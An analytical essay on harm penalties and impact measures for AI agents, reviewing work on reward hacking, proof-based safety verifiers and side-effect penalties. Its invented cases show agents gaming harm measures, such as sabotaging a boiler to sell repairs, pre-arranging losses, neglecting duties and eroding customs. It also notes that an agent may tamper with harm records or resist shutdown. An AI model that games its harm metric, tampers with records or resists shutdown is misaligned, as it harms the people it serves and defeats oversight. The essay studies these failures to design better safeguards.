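Richens and colleagues use their drug-dosing example to illustrate Goodhart's law as a danger of maximising utility alone. The law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But an agent that maximises harm-penalized utility also targets the harm score, so the law applies to that score too.

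### Proxies that no search can exploit

Could a harm penalty be imperfect and still safe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study a general form of this question for reinforcement learning, where an agent uses numerical rewards to learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random). Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of the true reward under policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total of a proxy for it. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

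$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ would then raise the proxy while making things worse. If no two such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth one point. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being truly worth less. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much.

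The proxy that omits only the kitchen is safe because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose the robot could also decide by tossing a coin, which is not part of the original example. Cleaning the attic with probability one half is worth 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen for certain is worth 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, so it is hackable.

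The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that this is the general rule. It applies when the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that we can adjust some policy's action probabilities slightly in any direction and stay within the set. An unhackable pair of rewards must then rank all the policies identically, or one of the rewards must give every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two linear functions don't increase in exactly the same direction, some small change will raise one and lower the other.

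Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem, because both sets contain open sets. For a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but a given proxy may not be one. The results assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

Skalse and colleagues don't discuss harm penalties, but their theorem covers the simplest kind, where an agent makes one decision among finitely many actions. The causal model then gives each action a fixed expected $V$, which serves as its reward. (Harm measured over a series of decisions can depend on the whole history, so it may not fit the assumptions.)

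At $\lambda=1$, the earlier scores were 0.8 for treatment 1, 0.7 for treatment 2 and 0.5 for no treatment. Suppose the correct weight is 2, so that treatment 2 should score only 0.6. The three options keep the same order. But suppose the agent can also toss a coin between treatment 1 and no treatment. Neither does any harm, so the coin toss scores 0.65 with both weights, which is below treatment 2 at $\lambda=1$ and above it at $\lambda=2$. A wrong $\lambda$ alone therefore makes the penalty hackable, even though the definition, the default and the causal model are all correct.

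The same example shows how strict the standard is. The misranked pair does no damage, because treatment 1 comes first with either weight and the agent would choose it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, so a harm-penalized agent won't necessarily misbehave. But the theorem does mean that an approximately correct penalty can't protect against every possible search. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit the policies available, limit the optimisation, or stop relying on reward maximisation.

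*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. By this standard, an agent that chose treatment 1 would not be hacking its proxy if the base policy was to leave patients untreated. The heating agent would be hacking its proxy if its schemes left the tenant worse off than the maintenance firm it replaced did.

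*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected proxy can rule out hacking in this weaker sense. For a harm penalty, feedback from people could correct mistakes in the harm formula, but feedback calculated from the formula would only bring the proxy closer to it.

### Where proof-based proposals get their definition of harm

Verifying that an AI system does no harm requires deciding what counts as harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, ranks possible sources of a safety specification from 0 to 7. Level 1 relies on the intuitions of human judges, and level 2 on rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. At level 3, people write formal rules for limited properties that are easy to express, and at level 6 they write them for comprehensive properties. A level 7 specification would encode everything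 that people might want in any context.

An appendix to Dalrymple and colleagues' paper sketches a definition of harm similar to that of Beckers and colleagues, with the same default utility. Halpern co-authored both papers. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the definition a good starting point but admit that applying it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

For simplicity, the appendix explains causation with the but-for test, while noting that the full definition is more complicated. A verifier that used the but-for test could produce a valid proof that an agent did a customer no harm by taking 100 pounds from her account the day before her bank failed, because she would have lost the money anyway.

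Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then a policy proved safe over those steps is safe with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90%. We can't allow for a flawed specification in the same way, since the agent may choose a plan precisely because the specification misjudges it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, which helps as long as one of them identifies the plan as harmful and the verifier gives that specification enough weight.

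Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious rule of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. Their verifier uses many theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and updates each theory's plausibility as data arrive. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The majority can outvote that member if we average the predictions, but taking the most pessimistic prediction among the members who are still plausible is safe as long as the right member is one of them.

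To decide which theories are still plausible, Bengio and colleagues rank them from most to least probable given the data so far. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. They prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is always kept. Whenever it is kept, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest estimate among the kept theories.

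The true theory must therefore have a nonzero prior probability, and it must include the right account of harm. Developers don't have to write that account down, but they need a process that produces data about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave that process to future work.

Bengio and colleagues also consider two theories, one that correctly predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the theories make the same predictions and no evidence can distinguish them. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the verifier keeps both and can reject an action when either theory predicts a high chance of harm. But if a harm goes unrecorded, the data begin to favour the wrong theory. They suggest that the system could avoid the first instance of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as a harm.

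The same reasoning applies to gaming. The theory that harm is whatever people would judge to be harm agrees in ordinary cases with the theory that harm is whatever Definition 3 of Richens and colleagues picks out. If people label the data, each case where they disagree with the formula is evidence for the first theory, which is the right one. But if a program labels the data by applying Definition 3, the first successful gaming of the definition is evidence for the second theory.

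Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a setting where harm was clearly defined. A simulated agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and harm occurred if its reward went above a fixed threshold. With a small $\alpha$ there was little harm, but the verifier rejected almost every action. With a large $\alpha$ the verifier usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true chance of harm was one half. As in the argument from search, the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate, and they list preventing this as an open problem.

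### What an imperfect specification can still rule out

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a proxy for harm can match our intuitions in normal situations and still fail as an optimisation target, so a capable system may need a very accurate specification. But they argue that a specification can be valuable without capturing everything we mean by harm.

One approach is to use a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such a condition would forbid many harmless actions, which makes the system less useful, but an agent can't use that kind of error to hurt anyone.

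Another approach is to guarantee that particular disasters won't happen. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of AI hardware with a remote kill switch and DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These guarantees don't require a view about how well off anyone would otherwise have been. The researchers think partial successes like these may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not. They also expect AI to help write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results. A designer could use this kind of search to find a loophole before an agent does.

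They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that there is no pressure to keep improving the score. This removes the incentive to keep lowering measured harm, but not the incentive in the numerical example, which comes from the profit and has no upper limit. If we replaced the penalty there with a rule that measured harm must be zero, the misjudged plans would satisfy the rule completely and still earn 120 pounds.

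The reply works best when we can describe the bad outcome directly. A list of dangerous DNA sequences may be incomplete, but whether a machine has made a listed sequence doesn't depend on a baseline. It is harder to list the ways of making a tenant pay for a repair that she should never have needed. Her landlord could forbid the agent to charge for work on anything it had adjusted in the past month. That rule would stop the scheme with the valve without defining harm, but the agent could still neglect the boiler until it failed and then charge her to fix it.

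## Can an agent pass harm off as benefit by worsening the default outcome?

The heating agent that loosens a tenant's valve and then charges her to tighten it makes its money by changing what happens if it does nothing. To see how the definitions score this, suppose the tenant's welfare is 10 if the agent leaves her boiler alone. On day 1 it loosens the valve, and from then on doing nothing leads to a flood that leaves her at 0. On day 2 it sells her a repair. The boiler works again, but the price and the disruption leave her at 6. (Neither paper discusses this case. Its scores, and those of the other invented cases below, follow from the published definitions.)

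### Breaking the boiler and selling the repair

If the default on day 2 is to do nothing, $U_{\text{default}}=0$ and $U_{\text{actual}}=6$, so Definition 3 gives a harm of 0 and a benefit of 6. If we instead compare the agent's actions over both days with leaving the boiler alone throughout, $U_{\text{default}}$ is 10 and the harm is 4.

Suppose the agent earns 3 from the sale and maximises its profit minus $2h$. The scheme scores 3 − 8 = −5 if harm is measured from day 1, so the agent drops it. It scores 3 if harm is measured from day 2, and the agent could then charge much more, because any sale that leaves the tenant above 0 counts as a benefit.

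The day-2 score goes wrong because Richens and colleagues hold fixed whatever the action can't affect. By day 2 that includes the loose valve, and the formula has no term for the agent having loosened it. The score is still correct in a narrow sense, because given the loose valve, the tenant is better off buying the repair than doing without it.

A reviewer who looks at both days together can simply measure from day 1. But if we score each action separately, we also need a score for loosening the valve, and this depends on what we think the agent would have done on day 2 if it had left the valve alone. We could assume any of the following:

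- **The same action.** The agent would have sold the tenant a repair anyway, for a boiler that didn't need one, and she would have ended up at 6. Loosening the valve made no difference, so the harm is 0.
- **The same policy.** The agent sells repairs only for loose valves, so it would have sold her nothing, and she would have had 10. The harm is 4.
- **The default.** We suppose that the agent does nothing on day 2, whether or not it loosened the valve. The tenant gets 0 with the loose valve and 10 without it, so the harm is 10.

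Measuring harm against an assumed default detects the scheme but overstates the loss, because it ignores the repair. If the agent loosened the valve by accident and tightened it for free the next morning, it would still score a harm of 10.

### Arranging for the loss to happen anyway

An agent can also prepare a second cause of the loss it intends to inflict. Suppose an agent manages a customer's account, which holds 10 pounds of credit. On Monday it sets up an instruction that will forfeit any remaining credit at midnight on Tuesday. At noon on Tuesday it takes the credit as a fee. The customer's welfare, counted in pounds of credit, depends on the two actions as follows:

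| | Agent takes the credit | Agent leaves the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in place | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction | 0 | 10 |

If we hold the agent's later conduct fixed, setting up the instruction did no harm, since the agent was going to take the credit anyway. Taking the credit did no harm either, since the customer would have lost it at midnight. But if the agent had done neither, the customer would still have her 10 pounds.

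An agent that is penalized for each harmful step gains a lot from the instruction. With $\lambda=2$, taking the credit scores 10 − 20 = −10 without the instruction and 10 with it.

Setting up the instruction on Monday counts as a harm of 10 if we assume that the agent follows its default afterwards. The default on Tuesday is to do nothing, which leaves the customer with 0 if the instruction is in place and 10 if it isn't.

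A rule that assumes the same policy gives a less reliable result. An agent scores 10 for setting up the instruction if it would otherwise have left the credit alone, but 0 if it would have taken the credit anyway. Training an agent against this rule could therefore reward a policy of taking the credit with or without the instruction. The agent never incurs the penalty for taking it without the instruction, because it always sets up the instruction first.

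The table compares the total harm that each rule finds:

| Rule | Valve and repair | Instruction and fee |
|---|---|---|
| Score each step, assuming the same later actions | 0 | 0 |
| Score each step, assuming the same later policy | 4 | 0 or 10 |
| Score each step, assuming default conduct afterwards | 10 | 10 |
| Compare the whole plan with the default plan | 4 | 10 |

Under Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm, the agent instead harms the customer on Tuesday. Let $T=1$ if the agent takes the credit, and let $F=1$ if the credit is forfeited at midnight, which happens only if the instruction is in place and $T=0$. In fact $T=1$ and $F=0$. If we hold $F$ at 0 and change $T$ to 0, the customer keeps her 10 pounds. Taking the credit is therefore an actual cause of her loss and, with a default utility of 10, it harmed her. Setting up the instruction is not a cause, because with $T=1$ she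 loses the credit whatever else we hold fixed.

The case has the same structure as the heart attack and the cannonball. In Richens and colleagues' version, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. They find a direct harm of 1 by ignoring the effect of Alice's robbery on Eve's behaviour. The account agent differs from Alice only in that it set up the threat that would otherwise have caused the harm.

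This makes the agent easier to catch in one respect. If the modeller leaves $F$ out, neither of the agent's actions is an actual cause by itself, but the two together are. A joint cause is awkward in Batman's case because it combines two unrelated events, but here the same agent took both actions, so we can hold it responsible for the pair.

### Harm by doing nothing

All the rules in the last table compare the agent's action with a default of doing nothing, and an agent can exploit this without touching the valve. Suppose the valve is wearing out. Tightening it now would cost the landlord 5 pounds, but the agent waits until only a paid repair can prevent the flood, then sells that repair to the tenant. The tenant ends up at 6 again.

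If the agent had done nothing on either day, she would have had 0, so its whole plan counts as a benefit of 6, even measured from day 1. Waiting is the default action, which always scores zero under the single-step rules.

Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help. If the agent maximises the landlord's savings minus $\lambda h$, waiting scores 0 and tightening the valve scores −5, whatever $\lambda$ is. A high $\lambda$ can even discourage an agent from helping. Suppose treatment 2 from the earlier example is the only treatment available. At $\lambda=4$ it scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, while withholding treatment scores 0.5. The agent therefore leaves everyone untreated, with a measured harm of zero, and half of them die, though only a fifth would have died with treatment.

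Richens and colleagues introduce the default action partly to avoid the opposite mistake of counting every failure to help as harm. In their version of a standard example, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have liked the clubs, but Alice owes him nothing, so the default is not giving them and the harm is zero. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is handing them over, and failing to do so does a harm of 1. A bystander with no duty of care who leaves a patient untreated does no harm by their definition, although they add that the failure to help may still be morally reprehensible.

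The heating agent is more like the clerk than the bystander, because looking after the boiler is its job. If we make routine maintenance the default, the tenant would have had 10, and waiting to sell her the repair caused a harm of 4. But the designer has to know the agent's duties and write them into the default, because neglecting an omitted duty would not count as harm.

### When the default action is the one that hurts

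A default based on duty also has a problem, since any action the agent has a duty to take then scores zero harm. Beckers and colleagues raise this objection to Definition 3 with the example of a doctor who prescribes a medicine to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. They think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, although by accident. But prescribing the medicine was the right thing to do, so it is the most obvious default, and with that default the harm is zero.

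Richens and colleagues reply that a question about harm includes a choice of default, and that a score of zero for the default action doesn't mean it is harmless. In their version of the case, a doctor follows clinical guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues take the question of whether the treatment harmed her to be about the treatment itself, so the natural comparison is with no treatment. On the figures used earlier, the harm is 0.5 if the default is no treatment and 0 if it is treatment 2.

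The reply works for someone who asks about a case after the fact and can choose the comparison that fits the question. The designer of a harm penalty has to choose before the agent acts, and the agent then looks for plans that score well under that choice. If the default is no treatment, the agent can neglect patients without penalty. If the default is following the guidelines, the agent isn't penalized for any harm caused by following them, even when it can tell that a particular patient is likely to be allergic. An agent can exploit either default even though the penalty correctly measures harm relative to it.

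### Wearing down a custom

An agent may also be able to change guidelines and customs. In Beckers and colleagues' version of the golf-club example, Batman decides not to give Robin clubs. Without further context, Robin has no reason to expect them, so the default utility is that of going without and there is no harm. But suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for many years, and Batman has bought him a set at the start of every season. Beckers and colleagues find it plausible that the default is now to receive a set, in which case Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs.

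If past gifts can create a default, withholding gifts can presumably remove it. Suppose a set of clubs is worth 10 to Robin each season, and the default is whatever he received the season before. If Batman stops giving, he causes a harm of 10 in the first season. After that, the default is no clubs and the harm is zero, though Robin is still 10 worse off every season than under the old custom.

Batman could also give a slightly cheaper set each year, lowering its value by 1 each time until it reaches zero after ten years. The measured harm is 1 a year, or 10 in total. Compared with the original custom, Robin loses 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 over those ten years, and he loses 10 every year after that.

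The tipping case suggests how a widely used AI system could do this on a larger scale. A payment agent used by most restaurants in an American city might make the tip option harder to find because shorter transactions earn it more. This harms the waiters at first, because their default includes a tip, but the default falls as fewer diners tip. Eventually the city's waiters are in the same position as those in Europe, and leaving no tip no longer counts as harm. A designer who takes the default from recent data would be measuring the agent against behaviour that the agent had changed.

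Freezing the default at the old custom prevents this, but it can give the wrong verdict when the custom changes for good reasons. If restaurants replaced tips with higher wages but the default action was still to leave a tip, every diner who didn't tip would count as harming the waiter, because the waiter would be better off with both the higher wage and a tip.

### Is a default utility safer than a default action?

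A fixed default utility gives the right result in the wage example. If the default is what a waiter used to earn with tips, and the new wage is at least as high, then H1 fails and no diner harms the waiter.

A default utility also handles neglect better, because it doesn't depend on picking out one action as normal. Beckers and colleagues allow failures to act to count as causes, such as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. Suppose we set the tenant's default utility at 10 before the agent does anything. If the agent waits for the valve to fail and sells her a repair, she ends up at 6, below the default, but she would have had 10 if the agent had tightened the valve in time. Waiting therefore harms her, even if the designer never listed maintenance among the agent's duties.

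However, nothing an agent does to people counts as harm if they remain at or above the default utility. Richens and colleagues give the example of Bob, who has 1 dollar. Alice hacks into his credit card and steals $K$ dollars, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $K$. If the default is the dollar Bob started with, Alice's theft doesn't count as harm, because he still has that dollar. They argue that one person's kindness shouldn't cancel another's theft, and their path-specific measure gives a harm of $K$. To get the same answer from a default utility, we would have to set it at $1+K$ or higher, so the default would depend on how much Alice decided to steal.

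An agent could use this loophole by taking money only from customers who had more than the default or whose bank would refund them. If the tenant would have had 15 and the default was 10, the agent could take 5 from her without it counting as harm. A higher default would reduce the opportunity, but more failures to help would then count as harm.

Richens and colleagues extend the golf-club example to show how this happens. Eve plans to rob Bob, but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who owes Bob nothing and doesn't know about the plan, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. The robbery counts as harm only if the default utility is higher than Bob's utility after it. But Bob would also have been better off if Alice had given him the clubs, so by that standard Alice harmed him too. Definition 3 avoids this result by using a separate default for each agent. Alice's default is keeping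 her clubs, and Eve's is leaving Bob alone.

Setting a default utility too late also leaves it open to the repair scheme. Beckers and colleagues let the default depend on context, and they consider drowning a defensible default for Betty, whose arm Veronica broke while pulling her from a river. If Veronica had pushed her in, the rescue would still count as harmless with drowning as the default, however many bones Veronica broke. Similarly, if we set the tenant's default utility on day 2 at 0 because a flood is coming, selling her the repair can't count as harm at any price.

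The context in their definition contains only factors from outside the causal model. The loose valve therefore can't lower the default if the model includes day 1, but if the model covers only the sale, the valve becomes part of the context, as it does under Definition 3. The repair scheme fails under either definition if the designer fixes the default before the agent acts and includes the agent's earlier actions in the model. A default utility helps in cases of neglect, but it also lets the agent take whatever people have above the threshold.

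### Threats and offers

Philosophers met a similar problem in the study of coercion, where they needed to distinguish threats from offers. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses a demand, while an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she accepts. Both definitions depend on a baseline. In a 1969 article, Robert Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, what would normally happen, from a moral baseline, what morality requires.

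Nozick's best-known example is a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what the owner morally ought to do. Nozick thought the baseline should be the course of events the slave himself would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat. Critics objected to letting the classification depend on the victim's preferences.

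The slave owner's habit has the same effect as the loose valve. Because he beats the slave regularly, a morning without a beating looks like a benefit compared with the statistical baseline. An AI system whose default was its own recent behaviour could do the same by giving a customer bad service for a month and then charging her for normal service.

Someone other than the proposer can also change what is normal. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes an addict who can normally buy drugs for 20 dollars, until the police arrest his dealer. A new dealer then offers him drugs if he beats someone up. By the statistical baseline this is purely an offer, because the addict can no longer expect to get the drugs any other way. It would still be purely an offer by that baseline if the new dealer had tipped off the police, though we would then have more reason to blame the new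 dealer for the addict's situation.

That difference would count under a rule proposed by the philosopher David Zimmerman. According to Kiener, Zimmerman held that an offer can coerce if the person making it actively prevents the other from being in a better situation. For example, an employer might offer someone a badly paid job while stopping her from looking for work elsewhere. The heating agent's repair fits this description, since the tenant would not need it if the agent had left the valve alone. *Coercive Wage Offers* traces the wrong of coercion to the loss of freedom, and Zimmerman meant his rule to work without any judgement about what is morally legitimate. A causal model should therefore be able to express the rule by measuring from day 1, with the agent's earlier interference replaced by its default conduct and the equations run forward.

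Zimmerman's rule doesn't cover neglect. Alan Wertheimer, who defended a moral baseline, considered a lifeguard who sees a swimmer in trouble and will rescue her only for a large payment. The lifeguard didn't put her in danger, and she is better off paying than drowning. But he leaves her worse off than she has a right to be in her dealings with him, so on Wertheimer's account his proposal can be coercive. The agent that waits for a valve to wear out and then sells the repair is in the same position.

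An agent can't lower a moral baseline by breaking things, since the tenant's right to a working boiler is the same on both days. But someone has to say what people have a right to, and Zimmerman notes that even philosophers who favour a moral baseline disagree about whether to base it on prior rights alone or also consider overall utility. Kiener reports the objection that moral definitions of coercion are circular. The same objection would apply to a definition of harm that used what the agent ought to do as its default, because we can't work out what the agent ought to do without already knowing which of its options would harm people.

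According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue in the claim. Richens and colleagues say much the same about the default action. This flexibility helps a court decide whether a contract is valid, because a judge can look at how the swimmer came to be in the water and what the lifeguard's job was. But an agent that maximises a harm-penalized utility needs its baseline chosen in advance. If its designer has not included a duty to maintain the boiler, the agent can let the valve wear out and count the repair as a benefit.

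## Which baselines are hardest to manipulate?

An agent that worsens the default outcome and then partly fixes it is exploiting one baseline, in which it does nothing from now on. To compare other baselines, suppose an agent manages a customer's electricity contract. She is paying 100 pounds a month when the agent takes over. In January the agent cancels her contract, which would leave her paying 150 pounds a month on an emergency tariff from February. In February it moves her to a new contract at 120 pounds a month, which earns the agent a commission.

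If the agent had done nothing, her old contract would have renewed in February at 110 pounds. If it had followed a switching rule that a consumer charity publishes, she would be paying 95. The regulator has ruled that the supplier overcharged her from the beginning and that she should pay only 80.

| Baseline | What we compare her 120-pound bill with | Comparison bill | Harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|
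| Starting state | Her bill when the agent took over | 100 | 20 |
| Inaction from the start | Her bill if the agent had never acted | 110 | 10 |
| Inaction from the current step | Her bill if the agent had done nothing in February | 150 | 0 |
| Trusted default policy | Her bill if the agent had followed the charity's rule from the start | 95 | 25 |
| Moral standard | The bill she was entitled to | 80 | 40 |

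Once the agent has taken over, its actions can change only the 150-pound figure. But the charity's rule resists manipulation here only because the comparison starts before the cancellation. If we applied the rule from February onwards, there might be nothing cheaper than 120 pounds, and the harm would be zero, just as it was for the boiler repair when we measured from day 2.

Researchers on side effects adopted inaction from the current step as a baseline because the starting state and inaction from the start had given their agents bad incentives. This counts in its favor, even though the argument above seems to rule it out.

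### Interference and offsetting

Research on side effects tries to stop an agent from making unnecessary changes to its surroundings, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. The usual method is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

$$\text{reward}=r-\beta\, d(s,s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the current state of the world, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far $s$ is from $s'$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treated the baseline $s'$ and the measure $d$ as separate choices and tested combinations of them.

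Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

$$d_{RR}(s,s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\{0,\;R(s',x)-R(s,x)\}$$

$\mathcal S$ is the set of all states, and $R(s,x)$ ranges from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning that the agent can't get from $s$ to $x$. In the discounted version, $R(s,x)$ is lower the longer the agent takes to get there. As in Definition 3 of Richens and colleagues, the maximum keeps gains from cancelling losses, but here the losses are in the agent's options rather than in anybody's welfare.

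Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a related measure, attainable utility preservation, in *Conservative Agency*. It penalises any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which they generated at random.

Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes, tuned the weight of each penalty, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the undesired behaviour.

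In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it. The agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Taking the dish is interference, meaning that the agent stops a change it didn't cause. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0. Nobody can restore the starting state once the sushi is eaten, so these agents reduced their penalty by keeping it from the person. With either inaction baseline, the agents scored close to 1, because the person also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

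In the Vase world, a vase will fall off the belt and break unless the agent removes it, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The agent scored 0 when the baseline was inaction from the start and the measure was discounted relative reachability. It took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back to break. This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own effects, including good ones. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so every moment it stayed whole added to the penalty. Using inaction from the current step as the baseline removed the incentive to offset, because the agent was penalized once for moving the vase and not for leaving it alone afterwards.

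Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with agents that planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of their world. They scored the agents 1 for completing the task and −2 for causing a side effect. The agent whose baseline was the starting state blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and the agent whose baseline was inaction from the start put a rescued vase back on its belt. The agent whose baseline was inaction from the current step behaved well in all five gridworlds.

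| Baseline | Interference | Offsetting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No |
| Inaction from the start | No | Yes, with most measures |
| Inaction from the current step | No | No |

These worlds were tiny, each built to bring out one bad incentive. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested penalties in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. In a task where new cells appear at random, an agent with the paper's penalty, measured against inaction from the current step, earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without a penalty. A cruder penalty for differences from the starting state worked well against side effects in tasks where little changed by itself. But in the task with random new cells, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned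 no reward.

### Krakovna's trade-off

Inaction from the current step looked like the best baseline until Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that it had a fundamental flaw. Her group had recommended that baseline two years earlier.

In one of her examples, a self-driving car has to accelerate to reach its destination, but if it then keeps going, it will hit a pedestrian crossing at a red light further along the road. Researchers often account for delayed effects by simulating what would happen if the agent took its next action and then did nothing more. The car therefore receives a penalty for the collision as soon as it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once it is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so the car receives no further penalty for hitting the pedestrian and might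 even be penalized for stopping.

We get a similar result if we replace the side-effect penalty with Definition 3 and set the pedestrian's utility to 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. Accelerating scores a harm of 1, and neither braking nor driving on afterwards adds any more, so the driver who brakes and the driver who hits her both total 1. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the car never moves in the baseline and the pedestrian lives, so braking scores 0 and hitting her scores 1.

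Krakovna argues that braking is a kind of offsetting, since it undoes the acceleration. A baseline that removes every incentive to offset also removes the incentive to clean up a danger that the agent has created. A baseline of inaction from the start keeps that incentive but also gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt. The cases differ in whether the effect being offset is part of the task, and neither baseline makes that distinction.

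She proposed going back to the baseline of inaction from the start and dealing with the vase through the task reward. If the agent earned a reward for every moment the vase was whole, not just for picking it up, it would lose reward by putting it back. Where this isn't feasible, the comparison could restart from the current state each time the agent earns a reward, with a simulation at each restart to detect delayed effects.

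Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on low-impact AI, replied that the example shows that the current-step penalty is time-inconsistent. The same collision counts as an effect of the agent's action at one moment and as the default at the next. Alex Turner suggested keeping the current-step comparison but replacing inaction with a simpler trained policy that captures what should normally happen. The penalty would then compare the car with an ordinary driver, who brakes at red lights.

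Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to relying on the task reward to stop an agent from undoing its work. A reward large enough to do this may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Many tasks have no single finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved. They suggest using a causal graph to prevent the agent from undoing the consequences of reaching its goal while allowing it to undo anything else, but this applies only to tasks with a definite goal.

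### What changes when only losses count

A side-effect penalty can apply to any change, while a harm measure counts only changes that leave a person worse off. Some side-effect measures also ignore gains, but they measure gains and losses in something other than a person's welfare. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation and a related method protect the agent's own options. The sushi and vase examples therefore need to be rescored using Definition 3 and the welfare of the people involved. The results are derived here rather than taken from any of these papers.

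Let the diner's utility be 0 while he is hungry and 1 once he has eaten. Taking his sushi does a harm of 1 if the baseline is inaction from the start, so the penalty now discourages interference. Taking it does no harm if the baseline is the starting state, because he is only as hungry as he was at the start. With that baseline, the penalty no longer gives the agent a reason to take the food, but it doesn't discourage taking it either.

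When the baseline is the starting state, an agent can again reduce measured harm by interfering if people's circumstances get worse for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose the electricity customer decides to give half her savings to her daughter, and a second agent measures her welfare by her bank balance. If its baseline is her starting balance, it can reduce the measured harm by blocking the gift.

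*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for whether an agent has an incentive to interfere. The incentive exists if some policy scores better than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the reward or penalty meant to prevent side effects remains. Counterfactual harm measured against a default policy always passes this test, because the default policy scores zero harm and no policy can score less. A starting-state baseline fails whenever people would become worse off by default.

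Offsetting changes more under a harm measure. Suppose the vase's owner has a utility of 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks. Saving the vase then does no harm compared with inaction from the start, so the agent has nothing to offset. This makes Krakovna's trade-off much less severe, because the baseline that makes the car brake no longer gives the agent a reason to break the vase after saving it.

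However, putting the vase back also counts as harmless, because the vase would have broken anyway. An agent that has improved someone's life can therefore undo the whole improvement without a penalty. The electricity agent could find the customer a 90-pound contract in February and add a 20-pound fee in March. She would then pay 110 pounds, the same as if the agent had never acted.

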